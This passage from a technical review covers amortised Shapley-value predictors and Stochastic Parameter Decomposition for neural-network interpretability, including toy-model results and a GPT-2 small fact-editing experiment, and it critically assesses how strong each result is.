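where L is the predictor's loss, L\* is the loss of the exact Shapley values and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d−1). For 196 patches, 2H is about 11.7. It grows only logarithmically, so even for the 38,912 subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues' language model it would be about 22. The bound justifies the training method, but it is less useful for measuring accuracy because L\* is normally unknown.

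### Learning from noisy labels

A simpler way to train a predictor is ordinary regression, with an estimated Shapley value as the label for each input. Earlier work recommended exact or high-quality labels, which take a lot of compute. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stochastic Amortization* that noisy labels, which take little compute, can be enough.

In the three-component game, the label for A that takes the least compute comes from adding the components in one random order. This label is 0 five times out of six and 6 otherwise, so it never equals the correct value, 1. But its average is 1, and a network that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average. Predicting 1 gives an average squared error of 5, while predicting the most common label, 0, gives 6.

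The same holds for any estimator. Let Γ(x) be the prediction and ã(x) a random label for input x. Then

E‖Γ(x) − ã(x)‖² = ‖Γ(x) − E[ã(x)]‖² + noise(x).

The noise term does not depend on the predictor, so it does not move the minimum. If the labels are unbiased (correct on average), the minimum is at the true Shapley values. Noise does slow training, however. For a linear predictor, Covert and colleagues derive an error bound that rises with the variance of the labels and falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps.

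Training on more data does not correct bias in the labels. Suppose the labels come from ablating one component at a time in the full model. They are then 0, 0 and 6 in every sample, with no noise, so a network can learn them perfectly and still be wrong about all three components. In experiments, Covert and colleagues found that labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with substantial bias, produced poor predictors. KernelSHAP labels worked well, although KernelSHAP is only approximately unbiased and its bias shrinks as the number of samples grows.

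The argument assumes an unlimited supply of inputs and labels, but in the experiments each training image had only one noisy label. The network therefore had to average out the noise across similar images, and if it had memorised its labels, it would have reproduced their noise. On ImageNette, the predictions were far more accurate than the labels, even when each label came from only 512 evaluations of the classifier, and the predictor also worked on new images.

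In a test with equal computing budgets, KernelSHAP had 2,440 evaluations per image, while the predictor's labels used 2,257 and its training used the rest. The predictor had the lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. FastSHAP's loss gave similar accuracy for the same compute, so the choice between it and regression is mostly practical. Regression works with any unbiased estimator, so it can also be used for quantities that have no least-squares form. One such quantity is how much each training image improves a classifier. Labels from five samples had a correlation of 0.58 with the long-run estimates, and the predictor trained on them reached 0.81.

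Covert and colleagues acknowledge that training could fail if the labels are very noisy, and that it is hard to predict how much compute the labels need.

### How accurate the predictions are

All three papers compare their predictors with KernelSHAP run until its estimates barely change. They then count how many evaluations per input a sampling method needs to be as accurate as one pass of the predictor.

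| Predictor | Features | Evaluations KernelSHAP needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, three tabular datasets | 12 to 96 | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| ViT Shapley, ImageNette | 196 | about 120,000 |
| Stochastic amortisation, ImageNette | 196 | 10,000 to 40,000 |

Better samplers reduce these numbers. On the tabular data, the fastest one needed 200 to 500 evaluations. Pairing each subset with its complement lowered the figure for ViT Shapley to about 40,000 per image, so the 30 million evaluations used in training would be enough to explain about 760 images directly. Training a predictor therefore saves computation when explaining a whole dataset, but not when explaining a few dozen images.

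Sampling converges slowly with 196 patches, so matching 40,000 samples is less impressive than it sounds. ViT Shapley's values correlated with the long-run estimates at nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. Those estimates took 30 minutes to two hours per image, so the comparison covers only 100 images.

Insertion and deletion tests do not require the true Shapley values. An insertion test adds patches to an empty image, the most important first, and records the probability of the class being explained. A deletion test removes them from the full image in the same order. The score is the area under the probability curve, so a good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The table gives the results for the correct class on ImageNette. RISE averages the classifier's predictions over 2,000 random masks per image, and LRP passes relevance backwards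 through the layers.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Converged KernelSHAP | 0.990 | 0.589 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The first two rows show how much performance is lost through amortisation. ViT Shapley lowers the deletion score by 0.260 compared with a random order, about 72% of the 0.362 reduction that converged Shapley values achieve. That percentage is approximate because the KernelSHAP score has a margin of error of 0.053. The insertion scores are too close together to be very informative, because the objects in these photographs are large and a random selection of patches soon reveals them.

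A good deletion score shows that the top-ranked patches matter more than the rest. The score depends only on the order of the patches, so it would be the same if every value were ten times too large. It also covers only one sequence of subsets out of the 2¹⁹⁶ possible subsets, so it does not show whether the low-ranked patches could be removed in some other combination. Covert and colleagues deleted patches with the same fine-tuned classifier that had supplied v(s) during training, which may favour their method. They repeated a related test with a separately trained classifier, and ViT Shapley still came first.

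They also measured how well the summed values of random sets of patches correlate with the drop in probability when those sets are removed. This tests the values themselves, but the methods scored almost the same for the correct class. ViT Shapley scored 0.711, LRP 0.705, and even SmoothGrad, whose deletion score was little better than that of a random order, reached 0.703. Removing more patches usually lowers the probability more, so any method with only positive scores probably gets much of this correlation from the number of patches alone. For the other classes, where removing patches often raises the probability, SmoothGrad fell to −0.683 while ViT Shapley stayed at 0.672.

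On ImageNette, whether FastSHAP beat KernelSHAP with the same surrogate depended on the test. FastSHAP did better when the important regions were removed (0.51 against 0.61, where lower is better) but worse when only those regions were kept (0.79 against 0.82, where higher is better). KernelSHAP ran with its default number of samples, so neither comparison measures the amortisation gap. The network used to score both methods was trained in the same way as EVAL-X, so it too was extrapolating at both ends of the curves.

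### From image patches to language models

More recent work on language models still mostly estimates Shapley values separately for each case. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) treats 100 adjectives as the players, which gives about 10³⁰ subsets, and estimates each adjective's value with KernelSHAP. *TokenShapley* (2025) attributes a model's output to tokens in its context. It draws on a method that computes exact Shapley values for nearest-neighbour models in polynomial time.

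Sampling methods have also improved. *ShapleyOG* (2026) estimates Shapley values with Gaussian processes, which infer a function from a limited number of observations. In its benchmark on a film-review game with 14 players, doubling the sampling budget from 4,096 to 8,192 reduced the lowest error in the comparison more than fivefold. That game has only 16,384 subsets of players, though, so a computer can still check them all. Better samplers make it harder for a predictor to compete on single inputs, but they also provide better labels for training one.

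*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a trained predictor for text classifiers. A BERT model reads the text once, and a linear layer turns each token's vector into a Shapley value. The predictor is trained by regression on precomputed estimates chosen for their stability. This is closer to the older practice of using high-quality labels than to stochastic amortisation.

The players in all four works are parts of the input or prompt. The regression argument would apply equally to internal components, since it requires only unbiased labels, but computing those labels would take a lot of compute. For a model with 38,912 subcomponents, adding them back in one random order takes 38,913 forward passes, even if each subcomponent is either present or absent for the whole sequence.

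A surrogate is also harder to justify when the components being removed are inside the model. Fine-tuning a classifier to tolerate missing patches changes how it handles incomplete images, but fine-tuning a language model to tolerate missing weights would change the computation that the researcher wants to explain. Without fine-tuning, the Shapley average includes many badly damaged models. Components are added in random order, so half the weight in a component's Shapley value falls on cases where fewer than half of the others are present. A language model missing that many components would probably produce nothing sensible. Causal importance involves much less damage, because it only removes components that the current input does not need.

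## One small network per subcomponent: Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Predictors of Shapley values score components that a researcher has already chosen, such as image patches or words. A network's weights have no obvious division into components. Single entries of a weight matrix are a poor choice, because a network usually spreads each computation over many of them. A researcher who wants to score components of the weights therefore also has to find them. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, trains the components and their importance predictors together.

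### The predecessor

SPD replaced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from earlier the same year. APD splits the target model's weights into components, each as large as the full set of weights. The components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple. AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview with one of the developers, explains why the components must be simple. A single component containing all the original weights would meet the first two requirements, since every forward pass would use just one component, but it would not make the network easier to understand.

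For each input, APD estimated every component's importance by gradient attribution, summed the k highest-scoring components, and ran the model again with only those. Training adjusted the chosen components to make this second pass match the target model's output. Another penalty pushed the matrices in each component towards low rank, which was APD's measure of simplicity.

The earlier method's memory use was one reason to replace it. One of the toy networks described below has two weight matrices of 50 × 1,000, or 100,000 numbers in total. Splitting that network into 100 full-size components requires storing 10 million numbers, and memory use grows in the same way for larger models.

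Choosing k caused more trouble. k is the number of components an average input needs, which a researcher knows for a toy model but rarely for a real one. APD found the right components only within a narrow range of settings. Components outside the top k also received no gradient, so training could not correct the error when the attributions wrongly left one out. Bushnaq and colleagues add that attribution errors do lasting damage, because the wrong components are then trained to perform the computation.

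### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD splits each weight matrix separately into C subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

When a vector of activations a reaches the matrix, subcomponent c computes a number, h = V_c · a, which Bushnaq and colleagues call its *inner activation*. It then adds h × U_c to the matrix's output, so its contribution is always a multiple of U_c. For example, with V_c = (1, −1), U_c = (0, 3) and a = (2, 1), the inner activation is 1 and the subcomponent contributes (0, 3).

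A subcomponent of a 50 × 1,000 matrix takes 1,050 numbers to store. With 100 subcomponents for each of the two matrices in the toy network, the total is 210,000, about a fiftieth of what APD needs.

SPD can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix's rank. A 2 × 5 matrix has a rank of at most 2, but SPD can still split it into five subcomponents, one for each input. This matters because networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which is known as *superposition*.

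SPD needs no penalty for complexity because every subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix. But it splits a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several layers into several subcomponents, which someone then has to group. In the toy models the groups were obvious. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* lists the missing grouping step among the method's limitations.

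### Random masks

Each subcomponent has an importance g on each input. SPD draws a random number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets the mask to

m = g + (1 − g)r.

With g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

| Importance g | Mask at r = 0 | Mask at r = 0.5 | Mask at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An importance of 1 always gives a mask of 1, while an importance of 0 leaves the mask completely random, so an unimportant subcomponent still runs at half strength on average. Each subcomponent gets its own r, and the masked model has to match the target model for any combination of r values drawn.

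Removing unimportant subcomponents completely would be simpler, but the predictors and subcomponents could then learn together to encode the model's output in the choice of which subcomponents to keep, much as L2X's selector and reader did with the choice of features.

Suppose a layer passes a two-dimensional vector on unchanged, so its weight matrix is the identity, and the vector always points in one of five directions, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon. The correct split has two subcomponents, and nearly every input needs both. A spurious split has five, each of which reads and writes one of the five directions. The subcomponent that matches the input passes it on perfectly by itself, so each input seems to need only one. The five add up to 2.5 times the identity, but two filler subcomponents that add up to −1.5 times the identity correct the total. If the predictors always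 give the filler a score of 0, and a score of 0 means complete removal, the spurious split goes undetected.

Random masks do reveal it. If a draw halves the filler's strength and removes the other four subcomponents, the output is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 times its correct value, and the reconstruction loss rises.

*Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, a post about APD, concludes that if the output must stay the same everywhere between "all components on" and "only the active ones on", the choice of mask can't do any useful computation. The function that chooses the mask can therefore be as complex as researchers like. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, lack this protection, so a very powerful encoder might find features that the network itself does not represent.

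### The four loss terms

SPD samples its masks at random, and one set per training step was enough. The last column gives the weight of each term in a model with five features.

| Loss term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 1 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | change in the output when every matrix has random masks | 1 |
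| Layerwise stochastic reconstruction | change in the output when only one matrix at a time has random masks | 1 |
| Importance minimality | sum of g to the power p over all subcomponents | 0.003, with p = 1 |

The layerwise term is there because masking every matrix at once gives noisy gradients. This term still compares the final outputs, so it takes one extra forward pass per matrix.

The exponent p can be greater than 1, although this would fail in a sparse autoencoder. With p = 2, an autoencoder can lower its penalty from 1 to 0.5 by splitting a feature of strength 1 into two of strength 0.5. Splitting a necessary subcomponent in two raises the penalty from about 1 to about 2, because the output needs both halves and each gets an importance of about 1.

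### The predictor

Every subcomponent has its own importance predictor, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain feed-forward network) that takes the subcomponent's inner activation h, a single number, and outputs another number. The MLP has one hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons with the GELU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). With 16 neurons, it has 49 trainable numbers: 16 input weights, 16 hidden biases, 16 output weights and one output bias. The predictors for the three-layer toy model had 128 hidden neurons, and therefore 385 trainable numbers each.

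The inner activation comes from an ordinary forward pass of the target model, so the masks do not affect it. The predictor has no access to the other subcomponents or to any other layer. It can learn, for instance, to output 0 when h is near zero and 1 when h is large, with a threshold suited to its subcomponent.

A *hard sigmoid* turns the MLP's raw output into an importance by replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, and leaving values in between unchanged. An ordinary sigmoid would never quite reach 0 or 1. But the hard sigmoid is flat below 0 and above 1, so it has no gradient there, and an output that drifted into either region would be stuck. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used two *leaky* versions, each with a slope of 0.01 on one side.

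| Raw output | Hard sigmoid | Leaky version for the masks | Leaky version for the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |

The slope below 0 lets the reconstruction loss raise outputs that have fallen below 0, and the slope above 1 lets the penalty lower outputs that have risen above 1. The slope below 0 also makes some importances slightly negative, which later turned out to be a mistake.

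### Learning importances without labels

Nobody tells the predictors which subcomponents matter. They learn from the damage that their own masks do. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the target model on a batch of inputs, and record its outputs and the activations that enter each weight matrix.
2. Compute every subcomponent's inner activation, and from it an importance.
3. Draw the random numbers and build the masks.
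4. Run the masked model and compare its output with the target model's.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and all the MLPs by gradient descent on the combined loss.

The gradient reaches the MLPs through the masks, as in DiffMask. Once r is fixed, the slope of m with respect to g is 1 − r. If lowering a mask makes the output worse, the gradient with respect to the mask reflects this, and a fraction 1 − r of that gradient passes to the importance. A draw of r = 0.1 passes on 90% and a draw of r = 0.9 only 10%, so the predictors learn most from the draws that ablate most.

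A small example shows where the importance ends up. Suppose one subcomponent adds w to an output that is otherwise correct. A mask of m leaves an error of w(1 − m), and 1 − m equals (1 − g)(1 − r). The average of (1 − r)² is 1/3, so the expected squared error is

w²(1 − g)²/3.

This falls steadily as g rises and reaches zero at g = 1. Without the minimality penalty, predictors that output 1 for every subcomponent on every input would therefore have a perfect reconstruction loss, provided that the subcomponents add up to the original weights. They would also be useless. With a penalty of βg, the best importance is

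g = 1 − 1.5β/w²,

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. For β = 0.003, the results are:

| Effect on the output, w | Best importance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 |

The penalty weight therefore determines how small an effect must be to count as nothing. In this example, the importance is 0.55 because the effect is weak and the penalty is just strong enough to push the importance partway down.

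SPD's penalty acts on the importances, not the weights. In APD, the complexity penalty shrank the components, which worked against the requirement that they add up to the original weights. In SPD, if an importance is 0.95 when it should be 1, the masks can fall as low as 0.95, but the subcomponent keeps its full size. Subcomponents with an importance of 0 still receive gradients, because their masks are rarely exactly 0.

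### Toy models with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The first kind compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature is present with probability 0.05, at a random strength between 0 and 1. Column i of W matters only when feature i is present, so each column should become one subcomponent. A harder version inserts an identity matrix between compression and reconstruction. Almost every input needs the whole identity matrix, so the matrix should split into only as many subcomponents as it has dimensions.

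The second kind has 100 features, embedded at random in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and only 50 neurons. It learns to compute x + ReLU(x) for each feature, so it has to share neurons between features. Other versions spread the neurons over two or three layers. The last column of the table gives the subcomponents SPD found for the matrices leading into the neurons and for those leading out.

| Target model | Expected mechanisms | Subcomponents found |
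|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 5 |
| The same, with an identity matrix | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | 40 |
| The same, with an identity matrix | 40 + 10 | 40 + 10 |
| 100 features, 50 neurons in one layer | 100 in; unclear out | 100 in, 50 out |
| 100 features, 50 neurons in two layers | 100 in, 50 out | 100 in, 50 out |
| 102 features, 51 neurons in three layers | 102 in, 51 out | 102 in, 51 out |

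The compression models give the cleanest evidence. In all four, the best-matching subcomponent for each column of W pointed in the same direction as the column, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000. The average ratio of the subcomponents' lengths to the columns' was between 0.992 and 1.031. APD's components shrank to about 0.9 of the columns' length in the two models without an identity matrix, and APD failed on the two with one. These matches don't rule out superfluous subcomponents, but in the smallest model SPD reduced 15 of its 20 subcomponents to almost nothing.

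The results for shared neurons need more careful interpretation. In the one-layer model, SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, so finding 100 for the input matrix doesn't show whether it can settle on the right number. The two-layer model is a better test because SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix. The results for two and three layers also varied with the random seed. In the two-layer model, the subcomponents used the neurons slightly more strongly than the target model did, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why.

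The correct decomposition of the one-layer model's output matrix was not known in advance. APD had split the matrix into about 100 pieces, one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are active together on almost any input, which suggests the network uses the matrix as a single linear map. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's split came from a badly chosen k.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that this left the interesting matrix unexplained and made the input matrix too easy. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so 100 rank-one pieces can each read off one feature without interference. Replying for Bushnaq and colleagues, one author defended the result for the output matrix, arguing that a network with this many overlapping features can do little better than apply one linear map, because reading out each result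 separately would add too much noise. But later work had suggested that the toy network does not really compute in superposition, and the author agreed that this made it a weaker test than they had hoped.

The importance plots also present the predictors favourably, because Bushnaq and colleagues made them using inputs with a single active feature, at a strength of 0.75. During training, at least one other feature was active 63% of the time that a given feature was active (1 − 0.99⁹⁹). The plots show that each predictor responds to its own feature when no other is active, but not how often it gives false positives when other features are active.

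Goodfire's *SPD paper report*, a record of the training runs, also notes that many importances in the three-layer model are slightly above 0. They have little effect on the masked model, but they would inflate L0, which counts every non-zero importance. A likely cause is the exponent p = 2, which makes the slope of the penalty proportional to the importance g. The penalty therefore does little to push importances that are already small all the way to 0.

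### Negative masks

The decomposition still depended on the strength of the minimality penalty. In the one-layer model with shared neurons, a weak penalty left many subcomponents of the input matrix active for a single feature. A moderate penalty gave the clean result in the table. A strong penalty split the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per feature, and many importances that should have been 1 were far below 1.

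This break-up looked like *feature splitting*, a known problem of sparse autoencoders, which find finer features as they are made larger. Parameter decomposition is supposed to avoid this problem. The resemblance was only partial, since the break-up came from a stronger penalty and not from a larger number of subcomponents. In a post accompanying their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues attributed the break-up to a mathematical error. The error seems to have been in the leaky sigmoid used for the masks, which allowed negative importances.

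They originally reasoned that if a subcomponent has no influence on the output, scaling it slightly below zero should do no harm. That holds when the influence is exactly zero. But if an MLP's raw output is −20, the importance is −0.2, the mask can fall anywhere between −0.2 and 1, and one draw in six is negative. A subcomponent with a negative mask subtracts what it would normally add. This adds nothing to the penalty, because the sigmoid used for the penalty turns −20 into 0.

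The predictors could therefore change the output in a way that the definition of importance does not allow, and adjust the change for each input. The post does not explain how this caused the splitting. One plausible explanation is that small negative masks cancelled some of the overlap between subcomponents, since a hundred feature-specific subcomponents that read from only 50 neurons are bound to pick up parts of each other's features. A split that should have had a high reconstruction loss would then have had an acceptably low one.

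Readers could not have seen the error in the published plots, because the plots show the importances from the sigmoid for the penalty, where negative values appear as 0. The clean results at moderate penalties came from the same faulty sigmoid, but they match the expected mechanisms, so they are probably still valid.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) keep every importance between 0 and 1, so no mask can be negative. This need not make the MLPs get stuck again, because a sigmoid can output exactly 0 for a raw value of −2 in the forward pass and still use a slope of 0.01 when computing gradients.

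### What one number leaves out

The inner activation is a poor guide to whether a subcomponent is necessary when several features share the same space. Suppose a subcomponent reads the first of the five pentagon directions. Its inner activation is 0.31 when only the first feature is present, at strength 0.31, and also when only a neighbouring feature is present, at full strength, because the cosine of the 72° angle between the two directions is 0.31. The subcomponent may be necessary in the first case and unnecessary in the second, but its predictor has to give both the same score.

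The earlier formula shows which way the predictor will err. Let q be the share of inputs with a given inner activation that really need the subcomponent. The best single score for all of them is

g = 1 − 1.5β/(qw²).

With w = 1 and β = 0.003, the score is 0.955 if one input in ten needs the subcomponent, and still 0.55 if only one in a hundred does. Because the reconstruction loss far outweighs the penalty, a predictor that cannot distinguish the inputs that need a subcomponent from those that don't will keep it even when most of them don't need it, which widens the amortisation gap.

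A predictor also has no information about what later layers do with a subcomponent's output. Suppose two subcomponents have inner activations h₁ and h₂, and a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). With h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, the neuron outputs 1, and the first subcomponent is essential. With h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 5, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the first subcomponent, as long as at least a fifth of the second remains. The first subcomponent's predictor receives 1 as input both times, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that importances computed layer by layer may keep some subcomponents active for this reason.

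Backups cause a similar problem. If the main subcomponent is always available, its backup's predictor can learn to output 0. But if the main one is sometimes inactive, the backup's predictor has to output a high score on those inputs, and it can't distinguish them from other inputs unless the backup's own inner activation differs. When it doesn't differ, both subcomponents get high scores on inputs where one would be enough.

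The compression models hardly test any of this. Each feature is a separate coordinate of their input, so if a subcomponent matches a column of W, its inner activation is proportional to the strength of one feature. In a language model, whether a subcomponent matters can depend on the rest of the sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues expected language models to need more capable predictors, and suggested letting each predictor read the inner activations of all subcomponents, or information from the whole network.

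## Predictors that read more than one activation

In a language model, even all the activations at a token may not be enough to tell whether a subcomponent matters there, because that can depend on other tokens. At each token, an attention head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' values. How much a key or value matters therefore depends on the queries of the tokens that attend to it, and those tokens often come later.

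*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives the example of "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model reaches "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. But if both produce the same activation, a predictor that reads only that activation has to give them the same score.

In later layers the two activations differ, because each one contains information from some of the text before "bank". This helps only partly, because tokens in most language models attend only backwards. An activation at "bank" can't contain information about a "manager" that comes later, whichever layer it is from.

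Induction heads show why a predictor may need to read more than one activation. An induction head continues a repeated pattern, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts B. In an earlier layer, an attention head at B records that the previous token was A. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A attends to B, because B follows an A, and copies it. The activations at B are the same whether or not a second A appears, but the induction head uses B's key and value only if it does.

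### An attention layer in front of the MLPs

Christensen and Smith, two independent researchers, kept SPD's separate MLP for each subcomponent and put a small attention layer in front. For each weight matrix, their predictor works as follows:

1. Take the activation vectors that enter the matrix, one per token.
2. Make a second copy of these vectors and add a learned vector for each token's position in the sequence.
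3. Compute queries and keys from the plain vectors, and values from the copies with positions.
4. Compare every query with every key, add a learned bias that depends on the distance between the two tokens, and turn the results into attention weights.
5. Average the values with these weights, and append the token's own vector with its position.
6. Feed the combined vector to each subcomponent's MLP, and turn the output into an importance with SPD's leaky hard sigmoid.

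For subcomponent c at token n, this gives

g = σ( γ_c [ softmax((q_n Kᵀ + r_n)/√d) V , x_n ] ),

where γ_c is the MLP, r_n contains the distance biases, d is the length of the vectors, and the brackets join two vectors end to end. Each MLP now reads 2d numbers where SPD's read one. With d = 16 and 16 hidden neurons, it has 545 trainable numbers instead of 49.

This attention layer is part of the predictor, so it doesn't have to ignore later tokens as the target model does. The published algorithm has no step that masks later tokens, and its table of distances is twice as long as the sequence. So the score for "bank" can apparently depend on a later "manager".

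The extra layer slows training, especially on long sequences. At 64 tokens, Christensen and Smith's training ran at 10 steps per second, compared with 12 for scalar-input MLPs. At 1,024 tokens, it ran at 6 steps per second, compared with 9 for the MLPs, and dropped to 2 without an optimised attention routine.

SPD's random masks give noisy gradients. Christensen and Smith also added a reconstruction loss that sets every mask exactly to its importance, and found that this helps training converge.

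### A toy model of induction

Their first target model was a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs. Its input is a sequence of 64 tokens, most of them drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128. A special token s appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The model has to predict the token m that follows the first s. Training and decomposition both count only this final prediction.

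Each query, key and value matrix started with 100 subcomponents. The table shows the average number active at each kind of token, then the number of different subcomponents used.

| Matrix | First s | m | Final s | Random token | Different subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, layer 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Key, layer 1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
| Value, layer 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
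| Query, layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| Key, layer 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value, layer 2 | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The first three rows show the first step of an induction head, in which m attends to the s before it. The last three show the second step, in which the final s attends to m and copies it. Copying takes several subcomponents because a single direction cannot reliably distinguish 128 possible tokens.

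The first row is the best evidence that the predictor uses other tokens. In layer 1, the activation at m depends only on the token and its position, which are both random. Only the neighbouring s identifies it as m, so a predictor that read only that activation could not score it 1 while scoring random tokens almost 0. The value matrix in layer 1 is weaker evidence. The two s tokens have identical content but get scores of 1 and 0, and the learned position vectors could be enough to tell them apart because the final s is always last.

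The key matrix in layer 1 also fits the two-step account less well than the other matrices do. If 0.183 is typical of the 61 tokens other than m and the two s tokens, the key subcomponent is active at about 11 of them per sequence, which the account doesn't explain. Some of those keys may be necessary, since every key affects how the softmax distributes attention.

Christensen and Smith tested how the first step works by changing the target model's inputs. They found that the layer 1 key matrix matches each token with the position after it. When they removed the position information from m's query, m's attention to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.094, even though the key of that s kept its position information. This result supports the account without relying on the predicted importances.

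The reconstruction results are weaker evidence. With every mask set to its importance, the KL divergence from the target model was only 0.0001, but the training loss included that same quantity. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) warn that training on it makes almost perfect scores trivial to achieve, whether or not the decomposition has captured more of the model's computation.

The attention weights matched well in layer 2 (a divergence of 0.002) but not in layer 1 (0.385). A likely reason is that the masked model removes the layer 1 queries at every token except m. Those tokens then spread their attention evenly, which doesn't hurt the only prediction that matters.

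As a baseline, Christensen and Smith used singular value decomposition to write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, then removed pieces one by one, choosing those whose removal did the least damage. SPD matched the model's output with fewer pieces. They compared the speed of the three kinds of predictor but not their accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse SPD's decomposition would have been without the attention layer.

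### Partial reconstruction

Christensen and Smith then turned to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, training can produce a computation that the target model doesn't perform. A few subcomponents in the last layer could learn to write "golf" directly, and the predictors could then give nearly everything in the earlier layers a score of 0. Christensen and Smith often saw a version of this, in which the last layer kept more subcomponents than it should have needed and the other layers became very sparse.

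Their remedy is a *partial reconstruction loss*. Each step picks a random subset M of the layers, masks the subcomponents in those layers, and leaves the target model's original weights everywhere else:

L = KL( output with only the layers in M masked, output of the target model ).

One version sets the masks equal to the importances, and another draws the masks at random. If the last layer has learned the shortcut and a step masks only the earlier layers, the last layer uses its original weights. Those weights do not contain the shortcut, so "golf" disappears from the output and the loss rises. If a step masks only the last layer, the shortcut may clash with what the intact earlier layers already supply.

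SPD's layerwise loss also leaves most of the model intact, but it masks only one matrix at a time, so it misses cases where one layer can compensate for another. In the GPT-2 run, each partial loss had a weight of 10, and each of the other reconstruction losses had a weight of 0.1.

Bushnaq and colleagues later used a similar loss, but to reduce computation. The layerwise loss would have taken 24 forward passes per step, one for each matrix in their language model. They instead drew a random number from 1 to 24 for every token and masked that many matrices at that token. This takes a single pass and still includes the cases where one matrix or all 24 are masked.

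### Golf and basketball in GPT-2 small

The GPT-2 run did not use the new attention layer. Its settings list the predictor type as "vector", meaning that each subcomponent's MLP reads the whole activation vector at its own token. The results therefore do not show whether the sequence-aware predictor works on a real language model.

It is also unclear how much of GPT-2 small the experiment covered. Christensen and Smith don't list the matrices they decomposed, but their loss samples among layers, which suggests there were several. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the work as covering a single layer in one passage and "parts of a larger model" in another. For any matrix it did cover, the decomposition describes only the computation needed for two sentences.

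For those two sentences, 96 subcomponents were active. This count doesn't capture all the computation, because a head whose query and key subcomponents all score 0 still runs and averages the values with equal weights. Christensen and Smith therefore decline to compare their sparsity with that of pruning methods.

Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer were active only in the basketball sentence, one at "obe" (the second part of "Kobe") and one at "Bryant". Another was active only in the golf sentence, at "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original GPT-2 weights:

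W ← W − (ûᵀ W v̂) û v̂ᵀ,

where v̂ is the direction the subcomponent reads and û the direction it writes, both scaled to length 1. If W turns v̂ into three units of û plus something perpendicular to û, the edit removes the three units and keeps the rest.

Removing the "Woods" direction sharply lowered the probability of "golf" and had little effect on basketball. For Bryant, removing the directions for both names caused the largest drop. Christensen and Smith suggest that "Kobe" alone is enough to indicate basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name. The edits left a set of 100 other facts largely unaffected. After the golf edit, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit had removed only the link from athlete to sport.

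This is a stronger test than running the masked model, because the edit changes the target model itself and applies to every input. It shows that the directions matter for these two predictions, but they may not represent golf and basketball. The two sentences differ in both the athlete and the sport, so a subcomponent that is active in only one of them could represent either. An edit that stopped GPT-2 from recognising Woods would also lower the probability of "golf". Testing the edited model on other facts about Woods would help settle this, but the examples Christensen and Smith print from their fact set include none about either athlete.

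Christensen and Smith take the results as evidence that some facts originate in the first MLP layer, earlier than previous work had suggested. Causal tracing, which corrupts the input and restores one internal activation at a time, indicated that editing these facts could work at any MLP layer from the first to about the sixth. Christensen and Smith then deleted the MLP layer where editing worked best for the Bryant sentence, and the model still answered correctly. They call this conclusive evidence that the fact is not stored there. That claim is too strong, because the model could also answer correctly if the layer did store the fact and other parts of the model made up for its loss, which is known as self-repair.

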